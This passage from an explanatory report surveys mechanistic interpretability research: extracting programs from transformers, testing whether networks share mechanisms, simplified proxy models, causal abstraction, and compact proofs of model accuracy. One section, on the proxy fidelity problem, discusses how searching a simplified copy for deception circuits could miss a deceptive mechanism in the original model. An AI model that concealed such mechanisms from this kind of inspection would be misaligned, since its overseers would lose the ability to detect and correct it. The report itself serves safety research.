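Copying a string with no repeated symbols takes a slightly longer program. One operation labels each position with the symbol just before it. Another finds the position whose label matches the symbol the network has just written, and outputs the symbol at that position. For example, if the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, it writes 6 next because the position holding 6 has the label 23. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that work this way in language models and named them induction heads, but here the method recovered the whole procedure automatically.

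The program for checking brackets nested up to four deep has four lines. An average can give only proportions, so the program measures depth against the start marker, which appears exactly once in the string. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The difference between the opening and closing shares equals the marker's share, so the depth is 1. The program allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the marker's share, and allows the string to end if the difference is zero.

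### How closely the programs match

Real networks satisfy the layer norm assumption only approximately, and pruning changes the outputs further, so the exact theorem no longer applies to the shortened program. Huang and colleagues instead measure how often the program agrees with the network on random inputs of up to 150 symbols. They call a program faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of these inputs, and they choose the shortest faithful program. The final programs match on 95% of inputs on average.

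A match means that the program and the network agree at every scored position, which is a demanding standard for long outputs. If they differed independently on 0.2% of symbols, they would differ somewhere in nearly 10% of 50-symbol outputs. But with a 90% match, the network could still violate a requirement in up to 100,000 of a million uses, even if someone proved that the program never would. The threshold suits Huang and colleagues' question of what algorithm the network uses. Someone who wanted a guarantee would choose the program that matches the network most closely rather than the shortest one.

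The transformers were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs up to three times as long. For brackets, the network has to predict at every position which symbols may come next.

| Task | Layers | Accuracy, up to 50 symbols | Accuracy, 101–150 symbols | Short program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 4 | 100% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Copying without repeats | 2 | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
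| Copying without repeats | 4 | 100% | 0% | No |
| Odd or even number of ones | 4 | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 4 | 50.0% | 0% | No |
| Brackets up to four deep | 1 | 100% | 98.3% | Yes |
| Brackets up to three deep | 1 | 100% | 100% | No |

The method tended to find short programs in networks that generalised to longer inputs. Eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks had at least one such network. For these tasks, the method succeeded on every network that generalised and failed on every one that didn't. The other 17 tasks were simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Networks generalised for 14 of these languages, and the method found programs for nine of the 14. It found none for the other three.

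The link between generalising to longer inputs and yielding a program weakened when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. For copying strings in which no two neighbouring symbols repeat, all ten networks generalised but only seven yielded programs. For a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalised but two yielded programs. Generalising to longer inputs is therefore a useful but unreliable sign that a short program can be found.

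### When no short program turns up

These failures are evidence against the claim that a network with good test results must contain a simple program. The four-layer copying network answered every short test input correctly and every long one incorrectly. The correct copying program is short, but it doesn't match the network's outputs on the long inputs. A program that matched the network on every input would have to reproduce its mistakes, and there is no reason to expect those mistakes to follow a short rule.

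Declaring a smaller domain does not always avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues required a match only up to 50 symbols for six networks that were almost perfect up to that length but failed on longer inputs. They could simplify three of the networks. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation with a constant reduced the match to nearly zero.

Most of these six networks had learned tasks, such as copying, for which the same method found short programs in other networks. Such a program would agree with an almost perfect network on nearly all short inputs, because both are right. A simple distillate that matches the network's outputs can therefore exist even when the method can't find one by simplifying the network's own computation. That kind of distillate may be enough if a specification concerns only outputs on short inputs. But someone still has to prove that it matches the network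 on every input in the domain, and a program with no connection to the network's internal steps doesn't help with that proof.

Even when a short program can solve a task, a network trained on that task may not have learned the program. MIPS recovered the standard method for binary addition from a tiny recurrent network, but the best transformer that Huang and colleagues trained for addition got only half of the short sums right. A recurrent network can solve parity, the odd-or-even task, with a single number as its hidden state, while the best transformer scored 63.2% on long inputs, where guessing would score about 50%.

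Huang and colleagues say that networks that fail on longer inputs shouldn't be expected to have short RASP programs, and they regard the failed searches as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method. This is reasonable for those networks, but a failed search can't prove that no program exists. For example, the three-deep bracket network was right on every test input, and changing one number in the four-deep program would give a correct program for the three-deep task. The search failed on the three-deep network because no constant could replace its layer normalisation.

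The choice of programming language also matters. One of the formal languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A Python program can check this with one stored bit, but theorists have shown that a close relative of the RASP version used here can't express it. The transformer trained on this formal language scored 100% at every length, but the method found no program for it.

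Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They suggest that the model may contain short programs for particular tasks. A less ambitious approach is to replace individual attention heads with programs and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

### Different programs with the same outputs

Even a program that matches a network perfectly may not be the one that the network runs. The two programs for adding the last five numbers, for example, came from the same network and differ only in whether MIPS tidied the weights first. These could be called the same algorithm written in different coordinates, but other cases are harder to explain that way.

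Nine networks that copied a string backwards, each with different random starting weights, yielded four different programs. Pruning the same network with different settings also gave different programs for 11 of 21 networks, counting only runs that reached a 90% match. The differences were usually modest, and for 17 of the 21 the pruned versions differed only in having extra or missing connections. But pruning finds a part of the network that is enough to reproduce the outputs, and more than one part may be enough.

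In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms in RASP that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check whether the result runs from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 1. The other two look for duplicates, because a list of ten numbers drawn from ten possibilities must include all of them if none repeats. Sun and Toneva turned each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants with different weights and designs. All 600 networks scored at least 96%, so it is almost impossible to tell from accuracy which algorithm each one used.

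To tell them apart, Sun and Toneva developed a test that compares activations. The test first creates a variant of a network that uses the same algorithm, by altering parts that don't affect the network's behaviour on the task. It then measures whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of a second network, where "closer" means that a linear transformation can convert one set of activations into the other with less error. If both networks use the same algorithm, each outcome should occur about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a network is almost always closer to its own variant, the score is near 0.

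Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-checking. The test was also run on pretrained language models that had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The results were consistent with earlier research, which had found that GPT-2 models and models from another family, Pythia, use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

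This test can show that two networks probably work differently, but it doesn't identify either algorithm. It could still help check an extracted program. Someone could build a transformer from the program, as Sun and Toneva did with their own programs, and compare its activations with the original network's. A low score would be a reason to doubt that the program describes the original network's mechanism, even if the outputs match.

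There is also no single correct answer to whether two algorithms are the same, because, as Sun and Toneva point out, it depends on how much detail one includes. All six are identical if an algorithm is just a rule that assigns outputs to inputs, but if it includes every intermediate number, almost any change in the weights makes a new one. They also cite work by Méloux and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

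The difference between algorithms matters when someone uses an extracted program to predict what a network does outside the declared domain. In the three-number version of Sun and Toneva's task, every list has three numbers, each 1, 2 or 3. Sorting and duplicate-checking programs agree on all 27 possible lists. But on the list 1, 2, 4, the sorting program returns no because the sorted list is not 1, 2, 3, while the duplicate-checking program returns yes because nothing repeats.

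## Simplified copies of language models and where they depart from the original

Researchers often simplify a language model to study it. For example, they may plot a few dimensions of its activations and assume the rest don't matter. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by running simplified transformers and comparing their predictions with those of the original networks.

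The simplified copies simplify attention heads, which score pairs of positions and turn the scores into weights. To score a pair, a head takes a list of numbers called a query from the current position and a list called a key from an earlier position. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this calculation in three ways:

- They found the few directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries, known as the top singular vectors, and discarded everything else.
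- They grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- They gave all the weight to the position with the highest score, which is called one-hot attention.

They worked out the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention needs no data.

### Brackets

In the main experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Each network had two layers, each with one attention head whose keys and queries were 32 numbers long. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The first layer seemed to work out the depth at each position, and the second seemed to use the depths to find that opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head.

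They tested the copies on three kinds of string. A string's pattern is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types.

| Test strings | Original's accuracy | Copy with fewer dimensions | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that appeared in training | 100% | Nearly 100% agreement, even with 4 dimensions | Close match |
| New patterns, nested up to ten deep | Nearly 100% | Much lower agreement | Close match |
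| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Lower agreement | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The strings with familiar patterns were unusually easy. They had at most 30 symbols, because long patterns rarely occur twice. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the same source as the training data, almost all had new patterns, and the copies did about as badly on them as on the long strings with new patterns. A random sample would therefore have revealed much of the disagreement. Only the more deeply nested strings were outside the training distribution.

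The copies with fewer dimensions probably failed because the strongest directions record only coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. Suppose a copy kept only this information and matched each position at an odd depth with the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth, and likewise for even depths. After `[()`, the depth is 1 and the only opening bracket at an odd depth is `[`, so the copy correctly predicts `]`. After `[({})`, the depth is again 1, but the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is `{`, at depth 3, so the copy wrongly predicts `}`. This copy would be right about every string nested one or two deep, so a test on only such strings would show perfect agreement.

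The errors of the real copies fit this explanation. On short strings with new patterns, their attention tended to miss the right position by an even number of places. An eight-dimensional copy also did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in some cases that the original got right. Anyone who tested only this copy would underestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting. That mistake is harmless with brackets, but with a dangerous skill it would make the original look safer than it is.

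One-hot attention had the opposite effect. On deep strings, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the highest weight but still makes the wrong prediction because it gives the other brackets too much weight. One-hot attention removes those other weights, which corrects some of these mistakes. Someone could then prove that the copy handles a deep string correctly when the original doesn't. An engineer therefore can't assume that a simplified copy will fail wherever the original fails.

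### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the transformers on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, and tested them on new Java functions and on three other programming languages. The transformers had four layers with four heads each, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. They counted how often the simplified copy agreed with the original on characters that the original had predicted correctly.

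Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unfamiliar languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable drop, perhaps because human-written code has other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

One head mattered far more than the others for repeated words. It appears to be an induction head, which helps the network copy earlier text. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, the copy's agreement with the original on those words fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Since the test included only characters that the original had predicted correctly, every disagreement was a mistake by the copy. The copy therefore again made the original look worse at handling unfamiliar inputs than it was.

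Simplified copies don't always match the original less well on unfamiliar inputs. On a third task, turning instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the copies matched the original about as well when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations as when it appeared in familiar ones. They matched it slightly less well on longer commands.

Choosing the directions or clusters from a wider range of inputs might help, but someone has to know which unfamiliar inputs to include. Even with the right data, this method can remove a feature that is essential for a few inputs, because it discards the directions with the least variation. These experiments used small networks and simplified only one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying an entire circuit might cause larger gaps.

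### Python programs for attention heads

Another way to simplify a head is to replace it with code. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write programs for the 1,664 heads in four pretrained language models. They ran the models on simple stories and recorded the weights that each head assigned. They then gave Claude a summary of these weights and asked it for a Python function that would produce the same weights from the text alone. Claude revised each program once after seeing where the program had done best and worst. Producing all the programs cost about \$150.

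Each program replaces only part of an attention head. It sets the attention weights, which determine where information comes from, but the original network's parameters still determine what information moves. The programs can also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose parsers are trained models, so a proof about a program that uses one would have to account for the parser too.

Hayes and colleagues measured how closely a program's weights $\hat{A}$ match the head's weights $A$ by their overlap, also called intersection over union:

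$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the program gives them 1, 0 and 0. Adding up the smaller weight for each word gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3. The overlap is the first sum divided by the second, or about 54%.

The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The programs were a much worse fit for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

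These averages use the best program in the library for each head, which Claude had written for a different head in 96% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. The programs Claude wrote specifically for TinyLlama's heads had an average overlap of only 28%. The library therefore works more as a collection of common patterns than as a set of explanations of individual heads. One common pattern puts most of the weight on the first word, and programs of this type were the best match for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads.

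Hayes and colleagues then replaced some of the models' heads with programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely words. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across three models, which would turn a perplexity of 10 into 11.6.

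The researchers also tried removing the same heads to see how much the programs contributed. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this always did more damage than replacing them, so the programs preserve something useful. In TinyLlama, removing heads was no worse than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were affected. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate seem to contribute very little to the output.

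The results on multiple-choice tests are harder to interpret, because a model's score can't show that a program describes a head correctly if the model does equally well without that head. With 30% to 40% of their heads replaced with programs, the models scored about as well as before, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do. But removing the heads gave nearly the same scores until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone.

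A small rise in perplexity, like unchanged accuracy, doesn't mean the simplified model agrees with the original network. The remaining heads are also harder to replace, and Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial fraction have overlaps below 60%.

### Anthropic's replacement models

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* keeps the model's attention heads and replaces its MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder" trained to reproduce the outputs of every MLP. The transcoder consists of features, each of which responds to a particular pattern in one layer's activations. An active feature can add to the MLP outputs in that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both errors and active features, so only a few features are active at a time.

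The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token (a word or part of a word). People can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. This makes the copy easier to understand, but the copy isn't a smaller model that a verifier could handle more easily.

When the researchers replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of their test prompts. They had kept only prompts for which the original's prediction was correct but less than 80% confident, so agreement might be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Agreement was low partly because errors build up. A small mistake in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on activations from the original model.

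For a closer match, the researchers build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and fix the attention weights and normalisation constants at the values they take there. They also add an error term to each MLP's output to make up whatever the features missed. If $y$ is the output of the original MLP and $\hat{y}$ is the output of the features, the error term is

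$$r = y - \hat{y}.$$

For example, if one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the features produce 4.4, the error term is 0.6. With these corrections, the local copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

This exact match isn't evidence that the features are right, because adding the missing amount would make any set of features match. With no features at all, the error term would be 5.0 and the match would still be exact. The local copy also stops being exact once anything changes. Anthropic's researchers compare it to approximating a curve near one point. For example, the line $6x - 9$ touches the curve $x^2$ at $x = 3$, where both equal 9. At $x = 4$ the line is at 15 and the curve is at 16, and at $x = 10$ they are at 51 and 100.

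Researchers use the local copy to form hypotheses about how the model reached its answer. They trace which features influenced each other and the output, then remove the less important ones to get a readable graph. They can also measure how much of the influence on the output comes from unexplained error terms. In one example graph, 61% of the influence went from the prompt to the output through features alone.

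To test whether the original model works this way, the researchers change a feature's contribution to the original's activations and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, for example, some features computed the last digit while others estimated the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed the two separate paths but didn't fully explain the result.

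Across many features, the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be larger, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers also made the same changes in the local copy and the original and compared the effects on later activations. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The effects in the two models differed considerably more in later layers.

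Interventions therefore provide evidence about the model's mechanism that the exact match doesn't. But they test only the features and prompts that someone chose. In these experiments the researchers also held the attention weights fixed, so they couldn't investigate why the model attends to one word rather than another.

The transcoder can also leave out steps. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it is unfaithful if the original model builds its representation of Copenhagen over several layers.

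The features may depend on chance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that sparse autoencoders, a closely related way of finding features, can learn different features when trained from different random starting weights. They consider this a limitation of using sparse autoencoders to stand in for the full model.

### Transformers trained to be simple

One can also train a network to be simple from the start instead of simplifying a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore has few connections, so its function is easier to trace.

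They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the network was fixed at its average activation. One of these circuits closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" transformers that predicted code equally well.

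Another works out whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This suggests a weakness. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens the average is only 0.02, so the model might mistake a long nested list for a flat one. (The RASP program for nested brackets avoids this problem because its start marker's share shrinks at the same rate.)

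Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. They could also make the sparse model predict an extra closing bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Understanding a small circuit can therefore help people predict how a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs. The dense models' similar failure suggests that they use a similar method, although another method could have the same weakness.

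*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be understood one at a time, far more than in a dense model. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense ones, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A sparse model is therefore useful for checking those models only if we can learn something about a dense model from it.

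Gao and colleagues connect the dense and sparse models with "bridges" before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, both to make these conversions accurate and to keep the output of mixed runs close to the dense model's. A mixed run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

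The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model, giving it code with a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They had found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They set this channel to its value for a single mark, translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

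In the second test, a new line should follow `return True`, and a colon should follow `while True`. Changing the relevant channel made the dense model more likely to predict a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

The tests show that a bridge can translate a meaningful change in the sparse model into one that has the expected effect on the dense model. This is evidence that the dense model represents something like the type of quotation mark. It doesn't show that the dense model works out the type by the same steps, or that the sparse model has a counterpart for everything in the dense one. The researchers chose each channel by hand, so success with two channels reveals little about what the bridges might have missed.

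Gao and colleagues say that, even for the sparse model, fixing the parts outside a circuit at their averages is an imperfect test of whether the circuit is faithful. They would like to train bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, and use these models in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

### The proxy fidelity problem

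A simplified copy of a language model may match the original's outputs but compute them differently, so either model may contain circuits that the other lacks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that if researchers trained such a copy, searched it for circuits that produce deception and found none, the original could still contain them.

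Finding a suspicious circuit in the copy is still useful, because researchers can look for its counterpart in the original and intervene on that. If they find none, they have nothing to test, and the original may still contain a dangerous mechanism that the simplification missed. Projection may discard a mechanism that accounts for little variation. In a local replacement model, the mechanism may be in an error term or in the fixed attention weights. A bridge may not translate it. With any of these methods, the mechanism may also be inactive on every input the researchers tried.

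Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a search covered. For example, a report could say that researchers found no deception circuit among the 10% of components and connections that most influenced the output. This is a much weaker claim than saying no such circuit exists. They also recommend combining these searches with behavioural tests, deliberate attempts to make the system fail and, where possible, formal verification.

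Even a careful explanation of a small network may prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. Researchers published an explanation of these networks in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Explanations of large language models are likely to need revision too, since this can happen even with small networks trained on exact mathematical rules.

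### Testing for the same mechanism

As one remedy, Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether the copy is a causal abstraction of the original. In a causal abstraction, each important variable in the copy corresponds to some part of the original, and changing either one has the same effect on the output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a way to test this with "interchange interventions", which move an intermediate value from one run of a model to another.

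Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first adds $a$ and $b$, then adds $c$. The simple model is

$$s = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = s + c.$$

To test this, we choose two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7). In the simple model, the second input gives $s = 9$. If we put this value into the run on the first input, the output changes from 6 to $9 + 3 = 12$. We then find the part of the network that supposedly stores $s$ and copy its activations from the run on the second input into the run on the first. If the proposal is right, the network should also output 12.

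If that part of the network stores $b + c$, its value on the second input is 12, and the output will be $1 + 12 = 13$. The test would then show that the proposal is wrong about this part. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs could not reveal the error, because the network and the simple model give the same sum for all of them.

Researchers can also use the same procedure to train a copy, adjusting it until interventions on it have the same effects as those on the original. This directly rewards the copy for matching the original's mechanism. A transcoder or sparse model trained this way might be more faithful than one trained only to match activations and outputs.

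Causal abstraction is hard to test in full. A thousand inputs give a million ordered pairs for each variable, so researchers usually test a sample. If the models matched on every pair of inputs in the declared domain, they would also give the same output on every input there, because swapping in a value from the same input changes nothing. Proving a complete match is therefore at least as hard as proving the second link. A match on a sample shows only that the two mechanisms agree on the tested inputs and variables, so the original could still have another mechanism that is active only on other inputs.

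Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a theoretical limit on how much the copy's internal computations can differ from the original's when the copy reproduces the original to a given accuracy. Matching outputs alone can't provide such a limit, as the sorting and duplicate-checking networks show. The limit would also have to use information about internal activations. Even then, a small average difference might not rule out a large one on a few inputs, so ruling out a mechanism throughout the declared domain would require a limit that holds for every input in it.

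## Proving facts about the original network: a transformer that finds the largest number

A guarantee about a network requires a limit on how far the network can depart from its simplified description on any input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out such limits for a very small transformer and used them to derive guarantees about its actual weights.

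The transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of those possible. On average, the networks answered correctly for 99.92% of all possible sequences.

We know that figure because there are only $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible sequences, and a computer can run the network on all of them. Doing so proves the network's exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. But every extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. With 20 numbers there are about $10^{36}$ sequences, and the same proof would take $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $10^{21}$ times as many as OpenAI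 used to train GPT-3.

### How the network finds the largest number

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output.

The head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. Suppose the largest number is 50 and two of the others are much smaller. If the remaining number is 49, about 77% of the head's attention goes to 50. If it is 47, about 98% does.

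The copying works for all but the smallest numbers, roughly those below 7. This hardly affects accuracy, since only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7. The order of the numbers also has a small effect on the output, by slightly changing the attention scores, and so does the last number, through a direct path that bypasses the attention head.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

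Each proof combines a calculation on a network's weights with a theorem that the result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The theorem holds for any network of this design, whatever its weights. A computer runs the calculation on one network's weights, and the result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network.

A wrong explanation can therefore lower the guarantee but can't make it false. Researchers usually test an explanation by fixing the supposedly unimportant parts of a network at their average values. The proofs instead use the worst values those parts could take, so if the network still gives the right answer, those parts can't change that answer.

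The shorter proofs use a bound of roughly this form. Let $a$ be the share of attention that goes to the largest number. Let $c$ be the smallest lead that copying this number gives the right answer over any wrong one. Let $h$ be the most that copying the other numbers could favour a wrong answer, and let $d$ be the most that the direct path and the order of the numbers could. The right answer then leads every wrong answer by at least

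$$a\,c - (1-a)\,h - d.$$

If this is above zero, the network is right. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, $c$ is typically at least 7 and $h$ is about 43. When the next largest number is three below the largest and the others are much smaller, the bound is

$$0.976 \times 7 - 0.024 \times 43 - d \approx 5.8 - d,$$

so the proof succeeds if $d$ is less than 5.8. When the next largest number is only one below, the bound is

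$$0.775 \times 7 - 0.225 \times 43 - d \approx -4.3 - d,$$

and the proof fails whatever $d$ is. The network may still be right about this sequence, but the calculation counts it as wrong. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of sequences for which the proof succeeds.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of doing this on all 151 networks. One was running every input, one was a "cubic" proof, which takes an amount of computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64 here), and the other 100 were variants of a shorter proof.

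The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. In the sequence (20, 50, 31, 42), the largest number is 50 and the last is 42. The proof checks simpler sequences that contain at most one value besides these two, such as (20, 50, 20, 42) and (31, 50, 31, 42), and assumes the worst order. If the network passes all the relevant simpler cases, it must also be right about the original sequence. There are at most $64^3$, or 262,144, combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other value, and each needs only a few checks.

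The 100 shorter proofs treat all numbers far enough below the largest as a single case and use the worst value that any of them gives, so they don't have to check every combination of three numbers. These are the average results for some of the proofs.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
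| Shorter, with exact attention scores | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Shorter, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Shorter still for large networks, with a cruder limit on the error in the scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column roughly measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. A proof that runs every input treats the whole network as a table with 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. The simplified scores in the fourth row save work only in larger networks.

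The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also works for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, it guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. But a guarantee of 95.3% still allows 47,000 errors in a million uses, and the shorter proofs allow far more.

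### Measuring how faithful an explanation is

According to the explanation, the head's attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number it is looking at. If this were exactly true, the table of attention scores would have rank one, meaning each entry would be a factor for its row times a factor for its column. Splitting the table into components and comparing the largest with the second largest measures how close it is to this form. On average, the largest was about 620 times the second.

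Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length that replace the real table with a rank-one version. Networks with a higher ratio, meaning a table closer to rank one, tended to get higher guarantees. In the clearest case, the guarantee on their fitted line rises from 54% of the true accuracy at a ratio of 500 to 58% at a ratio of 700. The relationship is real but fairly loose, since the ratio explained 41% of the variation between networks in that case and between 22% and 42% for longer sequences.

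Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation gives a higher guarantee. Across all 102 proofs, however, those that use more understanding give lower guarantees, because they use it to leave out more of the network.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. A tight bound shows that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof shows that it is simple. The proof doesn't depend on choosing representative inputs, so a high guarantee is good evidence that the explanation is faithful. A low guarantee is harder to interpret because a crude bounding method can produce one even when the explanation is fine.

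For example, the shorter proof in the table had a guarantee of only 34.9% until the researchers improved how it adds two worst cases. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, while another contributes −10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even. The total is always 0. But if a proof takes the worst value of each part separately, it gets 0 + (−10) = −10, as if the largest number could be even for one part and odd for the other. Combining the parts' typical values for each number before taking the worst case avoids most of this loss. This raised the guarantee to 70.2% without changing the networks.

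### Many small errors

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is unexplained noise. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Each matrix consists of a few strong patterns that the explanation covers and a remainder that looks random. The remainders have very little effect when multiplied together, but this is hard to prove without doing the multiplication, which the shortest proofs are meant to avoid.

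If we add 32 errors of size 0.1 with random signs, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 0.6. If we know only their sizes, we have to allow for all of them having the same sign, so the total could be 3.2, or 5.7 times as much. Multiplying four matrices of this network's size involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case can exceed the typical one by a factor of about $5.7^3$, or 180.

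In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns and measured how much the remaining error could change the difference between two scores for the same last number.

| How the error was found | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Best cheap bound | 5.67 |
| Bound from each matrix's largest component | 43 |
| Bound whose cost grows only with the number of weights | 97 |
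| Bound from the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

In these units, raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score. The true error is too small to make the head score a smaller number above a larger one, and the best of the bounds that take little compute is enough to prove this. With a bound of 97, the proof has to allow for errors as large as the difference between the scores for 50 and 36. A bound of 2,732 is useless because it is about six times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63. For the same network, switching to the bound whose required compute grows only with the number of weights cut the guaranteed accuracy from 64% to 29%.

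This network had one layer. A proof about a deeper network would have to allow for the worst combination of errors at every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Networks with an MLP

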